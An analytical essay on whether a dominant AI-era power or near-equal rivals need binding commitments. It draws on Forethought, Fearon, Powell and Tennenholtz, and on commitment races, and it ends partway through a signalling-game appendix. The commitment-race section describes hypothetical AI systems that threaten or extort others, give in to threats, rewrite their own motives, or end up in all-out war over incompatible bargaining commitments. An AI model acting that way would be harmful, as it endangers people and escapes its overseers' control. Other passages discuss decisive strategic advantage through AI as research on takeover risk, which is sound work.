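# Does a dominant AI power need binding commitments, or only rivals of near-equal strength?

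## What it means for a rival or a dominant power to bind itself

A commitment is a pledge to do or not do something in the future. States make commitments in treaties and constitutions, and companies make them in contracts and charters, but they can nearly always break them later if they accept the consequences. Some researchers expect that advanced AI systems could enforce a government's commitments much more tightly than any court or ally does now. Some also expect AI to make one state or company so much stronger than the rest that no outsider could enforce its commitments. If both are right, it matters who would still have reason to make a binding promise, and how far that promise would stop people from correcting a mistake later.

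*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a hypothetical in which the United States and China are close to an intelligence explosion. This is a period when AI systems speed up their own improvement. Both governments believe that without a deal one of them will end up controlling nearly everything, and that each has an even chance of being the one. Because both dislike risk, there is some division of future resources that each would prefer to gambling for the whole. Each therefore has a reason to sign, but also has to wonder whether the other will honour the deal if it pulls ahead.

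In the other case, which William MacAskill, a philosopher, imagines in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), there is a single dominant military power after the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The power could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government. It wants its constitution to last indefinitely, and it can build AI systems whose goal is to enforce it.

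MacAskill leaves open the important question of whether the constitution would restrain the rulers as well as the ruled. A power binds itself when it removes or penalises its own future options, and binds others when it removes or penalises theirs while keeping its own. For example, a constitution that takes the army out of its author's control binds the author. A dominant power might find it far more attractive to bind others, with a constitution that forbids everyone else to raise an army.

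### When a promise is credible

A promise influences other parties only if they expect its maker to keep it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure countries that fear its AI, calls a commitment credible when adversaries believe that the state will uphold it. Game theorists also require that this belief rest on the fact that keeping the promise will be the rational choice when the time comes. The paper adds that in practice people may go on believing a promise that fails this stricter test. The test is hard for a rising power to meet, because keeping its word may be rational today, while its rival can still retaliate, but not ten years later, when that threat may be gone.

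A state can bind itself by ensuring that it would lose a lot from a breach, or by taking a step that makes a breach nearly impossible. Patell and Guest call the second kind a foreclosure guarantee. Their example is a set of AI systems that would refuse to help crush another country, whoever gave the order. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse that reliably. They compare the idea to the strategist Thomas Schelling's paradox that power over an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself".

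### Whether one power could really win

MacAskill's case presupposes a decisive strategic advantage, a term that Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Patell and Guest use it for the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely, so a state that wins a war and loses its lead twenty years later never had a decisive advantage in this sense. A dominant power already has one, while a rising leader is a power that others expect to get one.

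*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that there is no fixed lead at which a state becomes dominant. Reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a week before China would not make the United States dominant, because dominance depends on the gap in capabilities. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein express this as an inequality, in a draft about rival AI systems whose logic also applies to states. The leader dominates if the time it needs to prepare an attack is shorter than the follower's lag plus the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. Suppose an attack takes six months to prepare and a defence takes two. A follower three months behind is safe after five months, before the attack is ready, but a follower five months behind would need seven months and loses. The model assumes that the two sides cannot bargain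 to avoid a fight, which binding promises would let them do.

Several prominent writers think such a victory is within reach. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of strategic thinking, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds the same view into a mathematical model of the race, in which the loser gets a payoff close to zero and has no credible way to strike back.

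The same paper's comparison with a nuclear standoff shows how much rests on that last condition. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal, D the damage if it fails, and I a fixed cost of trying. A state is indifferent between striking and waiting when the prize is worth

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If we ignore I, a strike with an even chance of working is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least as much as the damage from a failed strike. If π, the chance of success, is 10%, the prize must be worth at least nine times the damage, and as π approaches zero the required prize grows without limit. At 95%, a prize worth one nineteenth of the damage is enough. The argument over decisive advantage therefore depends largely on whether AI could push π close to one.

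Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubt that a lead in AI would let a country defeat a rival's second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, they say an attacker could try to find and destroy every weapon at once, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives. Submarines are the hardest target because seawater blocks radar and modern boats are quieter than the ocean around them. A single one that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads. Rivals can also jam sensors and play decoy recordings. Winter-Levy adds that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still cannot force Russia to give way on matters Russia cares about enough.

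Both concede that very fast AI progress could change the calculation, which is where the opposing case begins. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm its rivals without devastating retaliation, which no nuclear power has been able to do for decades. In their commentary *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and that if AGI breaks deterrence, countries will take grave risks to restore it before anyone wins.

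The doubters seem to have the stronger case as long as rivals have time to respond, since most of their evidence concerns measures and countermeasures that unfold over years. If the leap is sudden, both sides are guessing about inventions that nobody has made. Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage will be possible, which seems the right level of confidence.

Whether nuclear deterrence survives AI also affects who counts as an equal. Powers are near-equal rivals here if none could impose its will on the others without unacceptable losses. Russia and the United States meet that test despite their unequal economies. If deterrence survives, an AI leader among nuclear states would still be one rival among several, however rich it became, and would have the same reasons as any other rival to make promises. Even if a decisive advantage is impossible, adversaries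 who believe one is coming may attack to prevent it, as Patell and Guest note.

### What counts as lock-in

The main worry about very firm commitments is that they could settle the future too early. Writers on the subject call this lock-in, but they disagree about what the word covers. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) warns of humanity "getting locked into a bad set of futures" and defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change".

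Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and only a much smaller set of possibilities has any serious probability afterwards. These probabilities are the forecasts of a very well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather as random.

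MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". By that he means an effect that could easily not have happened, that lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be.

If a ruler with absolute power could change course tomorrow but never will, almost no uncertainty about the future remains, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count the case as lock-in. MacAskill counts it as path-dependence, regards such rulers as among the central cases, and criticizes definitions that exclude them. Ord's wording may not cover it, because the ruler can still change everything with an order. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that Ord's test requires first deciding whose options count, which becomes very hard once somebody has designed the decision-makers to dislike certain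 changes.

The definition of lock-in can settle the comparison between rivals and dominant powers before we look at any evidence. By Ord's test, two rivals who sign a treaty enforced by machines are locked in, because they have made change almost impossible. An absolute ruler may not count as locked in, however fixed the ruler's habits are. Anyone who uses that test will therefore tend to see promises between equals as the greater danger. The test of reduced uncertainty is better here because it treats the two cases alike.

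Its own acknowledged defect is that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to argument. That difference matters for revision, meaning the ability to change an arrangement because people have learned more or come to value other things. The same approach is also of little use for judging a ruler who has won but not yet decided anything, since many futures are still possible then. Even so, MacAskill thinks a global dictator's arrival would clearly be a path-dependent event, because the dictator may well want to entrench that power and would face little pressure to listen to opposing arguments.

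### What a commitment is for

A party may want to bind itself to reassure someone who could hurt it. Patell and Guest focus on this reason. A country that expected the United States to use AI to end its independence might decide to strike first, even at the risk of nuclear war. A believable American promise not to do so would lower that risk. They present the promise as being in America's own interest, since a preventive war would badly damage the United States even if it won.

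A party can also bind itself to win cooperation from someone it needs. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so they have to offer these supporters something they can count on. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that many governments fell because their own military or security forces launched a coup or let one succeed. The United States and China in the fifty-fifty case need each other in a similar way, because neither can have the safe share unless the other agrees to stop gambling.

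Finally, a party may want to control its own later self or its successors. Founders write constitutions partly because they distrust whoever comes next. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They contrast this with an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. The two findings are compatible, because even if few reigns end with the leader's death, those deaths may still open the way to a new ideology.

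Dominance weakens some of these purposes more than others. By definition, nobody can stop a power with a decisive advantage, so it seems to have no reason to reassure others. Its need for cooperation should also shrink as AI systems take over the work of soldiers and officials, but its successors remain as unpredictable as any other power's. These conclusions follow from the definitions alone, and a real power might not match them. Dominance has no clear threshold, so a leading power could be unsure whether it is dominant.

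### Who has reason to bind, and which binding lasts

Who has reason to make a commitment and which arrangement would be harder to undo are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second. They reason that rivals need commitments, which limit later choices, so a world of rivals will be harder to change, or that a dominant power needs no commitments, so its world stays open to correction.

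The strength of the motive for a commitment is a poor guide to how long the result will last or whether it includes a way out. A dominant power could fix the future by binding others, without promising anything itself. MacAskill suggests that it might even design a population that endorses the regime. Rivals could sign a treaty that machines enforce strictly for thirty years before it lapses, and MacAskill says that the AI-enforced treaties both sides would want need not last indefinitely. An arrangement can also be firm against everything except one approved route of change, such as a vote, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that kind of stability is plausibly good.

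The literature supports three positions on motive. One is that only rivals need commitments. A summary of the Forethought essay *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* describes a power-sharing agreement as a trade between possible outcomes, which works only while both outcomes remain possible. The expected gain from the trade shrinks with time, so the two sides should make a deal early. Once one side has won, it has nothing left to insure against. It may still choose to be generous, but it can do so one year at a time and keep the freedom to correct its mistakes, which it would lose by making an irrevocable promise.

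A second position is that a leader needs commitments too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that almost any group with views about the future would be tempted to keep it from straying too far. Even a group with no fixed views might want to guarantee good conditions for later generations to deliberate in. They add that AI could cause so much upheaval within a few years that human leaders would have to stabilise their societies just to live out their lives safely. MacAskill thinks that a hegemon would probably take steps to entrench itself. But most of these are reasons to bind other people. They give a leader reason to bind itself only if it distrusts its own future judgement, or if it distrusts its heirs and cannot restrain them while leaving itself free.

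The remaining position is that a leader may well want to bind itself but not be believed. Patell and Guest give two reasons. A penalty that would deter a state today may be trivial to it once AI has multiplied its wealth and strength, which they call the power-shift problem. And the people in charge may be replaced, or may change their aims as domination comes within reach, which they call the type-shift problem. They think their proposed measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain overwhelming power and would use it. But if the rival has realistic doubts on those points, a modest gain in trust might be enough to keep it from attacking, and the promise might have to hold only until the balance of power changed again. All of this concerns a rising leader, whose rivals have some reason to believe its promises because they can still hurt it.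 They would lose that reason once it had won.

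## Why near-equal rivals need binding agreements

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Two governments that agree about who would probably win could therefore both do better by dividing the prize roughly as a war would, without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives essentially two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to do this.

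One obstacle to agreement between rivals is that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about the coming campaign, but explaining to Russia how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

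Without a binding agreement, two governments can agree about their relative strength, fully understand each other's aims, and still go to war because one of them will have reason to break any deal once it is stronger.

### Why a rising power's promise fails

Fearon showed how a commitment problem can lead a declining state to start a war to forestall a rising one. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that the same mechanism lies behind several other kinds of conflict. In each, two sides have to divide a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either side can use force to secure a share permanently, but force destroys some of the benefits. If the balance of power shifts far enough and fast enough, the declining side will fight while it is still strong.

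A simple version of the argument needs four quantities:

- δ (delta) is the discount factor, meaning how much a benefit next period is worth today. If the prize is worth 1 in every period, the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − δ).
- p is the declining side's chance of winning a war now.
- q is its chance from the next period onwards, which is lower than p.
- c is the cost of war to each side, per period. (Powell instead has war destroy a fraction of the prize, which leaves the logic the same.)

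The winner of a war keeps the prize for ever, so fighting now is worth (p − c)/(1 − δ) to the declining side.

To buy peace, the rising side can hand over the entire prize this period, which is worth 1. Its promises about later periods have a limit. Once it is stronger, it can get (1 − q − c)/(1 − δ) by fighting, and nobody will believe that it would settle for less. Only the remainder is left for the declining side, so the best peace that the declining side can count on is worth

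1 + δ(q + c)/(1 − δ).

It will prefer war if (p − c)/(1 − δ) is greater than that, which simplifies to

p − δq > (1 − δ) + (1 + δ)c.

If both sides are very patient (δ close to 1), the declining side fights roughly when the drop in its chance of winning, p − q, is larger than the two sides' combined cost of war, 2c.

Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10, and war costs each side 0.1 per period. The declining side has a 70% chance of winning now and a 20% chance later, so war now is worth 6 to it. After the shift, the rising side could get 7 by fighting, which leaves at most 3 for the declining side. That 3 is worth 2.7 after discounting by one period, and the declining side can also get 1 in the first period, so the best peace is worth 3.7 to it. This is less than 6, so it attacks. If its later chance of winning were 60%, the best peace would be worth 7.3 and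 it would wait. The break-even point is a later chance of about 46%.

War in the first case leaves the declining side with 6 and the rising side with 2, out of a possible 10. A permanent split that gave the declining side 70% of the prize would leave them with 7 and 3, so both would sign it if they could be sure it would hold. It will not hold, because one period later the rising side can get 7 by force. The rising side therefore also loses by being unable to make a binding promise, and in this example it loses 1.

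Peace is harder to reach in Fearon's own version, where the rising side makes all the demands and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. With the same numbers, the best peace is worth only 1.9 to the declining side if its chance of winning later is 20%, and 5.5 if it is 60%. Both are below 6, so war follows either way. A real negotiation would probably fall between the two versions, since a declining power usually has some leverage left.

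Fearon writes that the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger, even though it may not expect an attack.

### When the mechanism leads to war

The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states approaching superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. A sudden AI lead is the kind of large, fast shift that the models identify as dangerous. But in the models the danger also depends on how much each side would lose in a war, and between nuclear powers those losses would be enormous. If each side in the example loses 0.3 per period from war instead of 0.1, fighting now is worth only 4 to the declining side and the best peace is worth 5.5, so it will accept a fall from 70% to 20% in its chance of winning.

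That safety disappears if AI would also let the rising side fight the later war with few losses. Suppose each side would lose 0.3 by fighting now, but the rising side expects to fight later without losses because it will have learned how to disarm its rival. It could then get 8 by force, so the best peace it can credibly offer the declining side falls to 2.8, less than the 4 that side gets by fighting now. The dispute over whether nuclear deterrence survives AI therefore matters here too. The most dangerous case is when deterrence still works today but both sides expect it to fail soon.

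A related problem arises when striking first gives a large advantage. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated encounters make cooperation possible in many games, but they don't help here because the first betrayal may kill the victim. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a state that chooses to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

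Conceding a source of power can also change the balance between rivals. Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in 1939, largely because its leaders thought he would use them to press for more. Powell finds that such shifts can cause war only if the jump in military strength is large compared with what fighting would destroy.

Fearon thinks this problem contributed to the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, and Austria feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. A Russian promise of restraint might have suited everyone, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Still, he does not claim that these fears were enough to cause the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped Russia would back down. The political scientist Erik Gartzke goes further in *War Is in the Error Term*, arguing that the conditions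 Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether war breaks out in any particular case is partly a matter of chance. The inequality above is therefore best read as a test of whether a peace is fragile.

Better information would not always stabilize a fragile peace. Powell points out that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and went to war because it was unwilling to satisfy them. He also notes that a state may fight because deterring an enemy indefinitely costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. An agreement that reliably limited both sides' forces would remove that motive, but an exchange of information would not.

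A rising state can give away some of the sources of its new strength, a remedy that does not require anyone to trust a promise. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as an example, since a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

### Sharing the prize before anyone has won

In those models everyone knows which side is rising, but in the race between the United States and China described in Fin Moorhouse's essay for Forethought, either side could win, and the two governments agree on the odds. They want a deal for much the same reason that two homeowners might want to insure each other against fire.

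In Moorhouse's example, the winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Each government's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is as big an improvement as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Without a deal, a government with probability p of winning has an expected utility of 4p, the same as it would get from a guaranteed 10^(4p) units. At even odds, that is 100 units, while an even split would give it 5,000.

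The surplus from a deal is whatever remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received the minimum that it would accept.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Follower's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an even split to the race as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, both sides would still prefer some deal to the race, but it has to favour the leader. A leader with a 99% chance of winning would insist on at least 91% of everything.

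The surplus shrinks as the odds move away from even, and Moorhouse argues that both sides should expect it to shrink over time. Rational forecasters cannot expect their own estimate to move in a known direction, because they would already have adjusted it. So if the leader's chance is 90% today, it might be 99% or 81% next year with equal probability. The surplus would then be 879 or about 8,260, an average of around 4,570, compared with 6,016 today. From any starting point, the surplus falls more if the race becomes more lopsided than it rises if the race becomes closer.

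The leader may still be tempted to hold out, because its alternative to a deal, continuing to race, becomes more valuable on average over time. But the surplus from a deal is larger now than it will be later, so the follower can compensate the leader by offering it a larger share. Once one side has won, the surplus is zero. Moorhouse therefore concludes that the two powers make such deals "early, or never".

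### How much depends on the assumptions

The reason to make a deal depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. If governments valued every unit equally, each would demand 5,000.5 units at even odds. The two demands would use up the whole prize, so neither government would have a reason to make a deal.

If fighting destroyed part of the prize, even governments that are indifferent to risk would have a reason to make a deal. If the contest destroyed a tenth of the winner's prize, for example, a deal would save about 1,000 units. But it would save the same amount at odds of 50%, 90% or 99%, so these governments would lose nothing by waiting as long as the contest was still undecided. The claim that rivals will never make a deal once the contest is decided therefore depends less on their attitude to risk than the claim that they should make one early. No one knows how risk-averse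 a real government would be about resources far beyond what it now controls. One that mainly wanted to secure its citizens' prosperity might be very cautious, while one that wanted to spread its ideology as widely as possible might value the last unit nearly as much as the first.

The surplus also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the winner got 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000, each side would accept 3,000 for certain instead of an even chance of winning, and the surplus would fall from 9,800 to 4,000. A loser that still had a working nuclear deterrent would presumably be closer to this case. If neither government expected a decisive winner, they would have little to insure against.

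Moorhouse assumes that the two governments agree on the odds, but Russia and Japan in 1904 show that rivals may not. His numbers leave a lot of room for overconfidence. If each side were 90% sure of winning, their minimum demands would add up to about 7,960 units, and a deal would still be possible. Only when both were more than about 92% sure would an even split fail to satisfy either of them. If the governments valued every unit equally, any mutual overconfidence would prevent a deal unless fighting was costly.

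The most serious difficulty is that the side that pulls ahead can gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose the parties have agreed to split 10,000 units evenly, and one could try to seize them all, ending up with 1 unit if it failed. With logarithmic utility, it would try only if its chance of success were above about 92%. At lower odds it would prefer the certain half, so the agreement would need no enforcement. Once its odds passed that threshold, something would have to hold it back, but by then the follower would have lost most of its ability to do so.

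Moorhouse accepts this. He says the threat of sanctions or a bad reputation would not matter to a state that could win everything by reneging. He is unsure whether such a deal could be made to hold, but is more hopeful than not. The mechanisms he considers include AI systems that enforce the terms. He also suggests that the two powers could grow in step while monitoring each other, so that neither ever came close to being able to win with a single breach. He admits that a country might still develop the decisive technology in secret.

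The problem that Fearon and Powell identified also arises in a model built around insurance. Rivals can gain from an agreement, possibly a great deal, but it is most likely to fail when one of them gains strength quickly. In Fearon's model, each side knows exactly what the other wants. If the follower has to guess whether the leader would be ruthless, the leader must also send a convincing signal.

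### What better means of commitment would change

AI might make promises between rivals far easier to believe. Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways this could happen when no single AI system dominates. She defines commitment ability as an agent's capacity to give others as accurate a picture of what it will do as it has itself. The approach with the most developed theory is mutual transparency, in which systems inspect each other's code.

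Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* what binding commitments could achieve in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet once both defect and get 1 each.

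In Tennenholtz's model, each player submits a computer program that chooses for them and can read the other program's text. Suppose one player's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If the other player submits the same program, both get 3. If the other player submits anything else, the first program defects and the other player gets at most 1. So neither player gains by switching programs, and they cooperate in a single encounter, with no court and no future meetings in which to punish cheating.

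He then proved a much more general result. The programs can sustain any outcome that the players could reach by choosing their strategies separately, as long as it gives each player at least the lowest payoff to which the others could hold that player. Each program contains instructions for the agreed outcome and for punishing any single player who submits a different program. Fearon's gunslingers could put away their guns this way if programs controlled the guns and each man could read the other's program. In the numerical example, the rising state could install a program that kept handing over 70% of the prize after the state had become stronger.

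Checking for an identical program is fragile, since the players would have to coordinate on exactly the same text. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and studies programs that run their opponent's program, so that two programs that behave alike are treated alike. The earlier *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent would do against it. This resembles "tit for tat", the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, but it works in a game played only once.

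Leskelä doubts that this carries over easily to the kind of AI that companies actually build. Large trained systems are opaque, so having the code is far from enough to predict what the system will do. Even a system that had rebuilt itself to be readable might have changed something in the outside world beforehand, and checking for this would take a lot of resources. A weaker party would find a stronger one particularly hard to inspect. She thinks AI systems may be bad at making credible commitments at first and become good at it later, once they can redesign themselves to be more transparent. That would be a problem for the United States and China in Moorhouse's example, who need the commitment early.

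Her survey covers several ways around the problem:

- Rivals could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them, whose only job would be to check whether each party means what it says. This would be costly, and nobody knows how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be. Researchers still cannot fully predict a worm with 302 neurons.
- Systems that already trust each other, perhaps because they share components or a history, could vouch for one another to outsiders.
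- A party could hand a decision to a simple automatic device whose workings are obvious, as the Soviet Union apparently did with a system for launching a nuclear retaliation. Such devices cope badly with surprises, and unexpected weather has caused false alarms in nuclear warning systems.
- It could appoint a delegate with different incentives from its own, as a company does when it tells a manager to defend market share whatever this does to profits. The other side still has to believe that the delegate's instructions are real.
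- It could rely on its reputation, though Leskelä thinks this gives little assurance when the stakes keep rising, because almost anyone would be honest while the stakes were low in order to be believed when they were high.

None of these seems strong enough on its own to bind a government that could win everything by cheating, and Leskelä finds potentially serious drawbacks in all of them. Some could work in combination, if the gains from a deal were large enough to justify them.

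Stronger commitments between rivals may also hurt everyone else. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper on conditional promises, gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. The promise removes the reason to undercut and can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. Moorhouse defends voluntary deals partly on the ground that the parties gain and nobody else is hurt. A pact between the two strongest powers to divide future resources might hurt other countries unless it also left something for them.

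### The race to commit first

Tennenholtz's theorem shows that programs can sustain a huge range of agreements, including very lopsided ones, but it doesn't determine which one they will reach. In Moorhouse's example at even odds, both sides would accept any division between 1% and 99%. So each would want to be the first to announce, irrevocably, that it will take 90% or nothing.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. They will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they will give in to any threat that is credible enough. Committing first gives such agents a big advantage. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve,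 but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

His more worrying example involves no aggression. Two AI systems each think about bargaining, and each decides to severely punish anyone who tries to bully it. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same proportion of its maximum possible gain. Both are reasonable definitions of a fair deal, but they sometimes produce different divisions. When the systems meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up in all-out war.

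In the numerical example of preventive war, binding commitments could either prevent a war or cause one. War would leave the declining side with 6 out of 10 and the rising side with 2, so both would prefer any permanent split that gave the declining side between 60% and 80%. Fearon observes that if the declining side could commit itself to fight later instead of accepting worse terms, its position would not weaken and it would have no need to attack now. But if it committed to accept no less than 80%, while the rising side committed to concede no more than 60%, their commitments would cause a war.

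Kokotajlo argues that even an advanced AI that saw the danger would have an incentive to commit before thinking for too long, because a commitment only influences those who learn of it before making their own. Both sides would gain if both took their time, but each is tempted to go first. One objection is that extortion and ruinous feuds are fairly rare among people. He replies that both do happen where there is no authority to stop them, and that an AI system might be able to rewrite its own motives at will, which people cannot do. He held these views loosely when he published them and wrote that he was not certain the problem was a big one. In 2020 he added that he thought it was among the most important things to think about.

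Leskelä gives a reason to think cooperation could become easier to commit to than extortion. Proving that you will carry out a promise or threat often requires the other side's help with checking. People will help verify a deal that benefits them, but they have little reason to help verify a threat against themselves. A kidnapper, for example, can't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. She notes an exception for simple automatic devices, which work better for destructive threats than for complicated bargains. These devices would also be the easiest for a state in a hurry to build.

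A bolder reply, posted online in 2025 as *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), first argued that an agent can escape the race by not modeling its opponent until it has made its own commitment, since it cannot give in to a threat it has not considered. Within days the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and retreated to a narrower claim. If both sides have already made demands that overlap slightly, the proposed method could keep the overlap from leading to disaster. Even that would be useful, because most of the harm in Kokotajlo's example comes from an all-out response to a modest disagreement.

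For governments, the practical difference is probably whether they make commitments alone or together. If two states negotiate a text, read each other's enforcement programs and activate them at the same time, they will discover any incompatible demands while they can still change them. A state that secretly gives an AI system fixed instructions about what terms to refuse may discover the conflict too late. Negotiation doesn't entirely end the race to commit first, since either state can try to bind itself before the talks begin, and the larger the gains from a deal, the more it stands to win by doing so.

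## The power that is about to become dominant

A rising leader needs to reassure rivals that can still attack it, but its promises are about how it will act once they can no longer punish it for breaking them. In Fearon's and Powell's models, the side that grows stronger still loses something if it fights later, whereas a leader with a decisive strategic advantage would lose almost nothing.

Patell and Guest study this problem for the United States, the country most likely to become dominant. It had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, against 15% for China, according to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The AI Balance of Power*. They propose that the United States promise not to "trample" its adversaries, meaning that it would not use AI to threaten their survival as independent countries. It could still become far richer than its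 adversaries, and it would not owe them a share of anything. This is a smaller concession than the power-sharing deal in Moorhouse's essay, but the promise would have to hold through the same change in relative strength.

### Why a promise made today may not hold

Under the power-shift problem, penalties shrink relative to the leader's economy as it grows. Suppose the United States handed over assets worth a fifth of its annual income as security for its promise. If AI then made its economy ten times as large, losing those assets would cost it 2% of a year's income, which a government might well accept to get rid of a rival for good.

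The shift in power also makes present behaviour weak evidence of future behaviour. The United States now has to consider how Russia and China would respond to anything it does, so they can infer little from its restraint today about what it would do if it could ignore them.

The type-shift problem is that leaders or their aims may change. This is especially hard to rule out because no one in government has ever held the power that a decisive advantage would bring. Even a long record of moderation is therefore a poor guide to how leaders would use that power, and Patell and Guest think adversaries may assume the worst by default.

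The two problems make each other worse. A penalty has to be large enough to restrain the most aggressive leader who might plausibly take over, and to matter in an economy that does not exist yet.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Private assurances require no sacrifice, so an aggressive government would give them as readily as a restrained one. A costly signal is an action burdensome enough to reveal something about a state's intentions or to change what it will want to do later. Patell and Guest use a classification from political scientist Kai Quek, which sorts these signals by when the state bears the cost and whether the amount depends on its later conduct.

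| Signal | When the leader pays | Does it pay more if it breaks its promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Yes | Making a public pledge that puts its reputation at stake |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | No | Maintaining a nuclear base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Yes | Placing assets with a third party |

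The troops and the base are standard examples of how a state shows that it is willing to fight, but showing that it will hold back is harder. Sunk and installment costs are the same whether the leader keeps its promise or breaks it, so they cannot affect its decision once it is dominant. They could help only as evidence of what kind of state was willing to bear them.

Tying hands does affect the decision, but the usual penalty is a loss of reputation, which may be small here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain. A bad reputation abroad would also matter little to a state that could win everything, as Moorhouse accepts. Patell and Guest think some cost would remain, since a country might prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough.

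They suggest several ways existing American institutions could discourage broken promises. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. One proposed war powers law covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces lasting more than a week", but an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Current law also leaves a gap for covert action, because it lets a president limit notice to a handful of congressional leaders and sometimes delay it.

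Tighter rules could also alarm the countries they are meant to reassure. If the Pentagon announced new controls on AI-derived weapons, a rival might conclude that such weapons were close. A government's promise may also not be enough when private companies build the AI. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military analysts consistently treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

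### The signalling game

Their appendices put the argument into a game between a leader and a rival. In the version with tied hands, it runs as follows:

1. Chance makes the leader either restrained or aggressive. The leader knows which it is, while the rival knows only the odds.
2. The leader chooses a penalty, m, which it will pay if it ever overruns the rival.
3. The rival sees the penalty and decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side c and ends the game.
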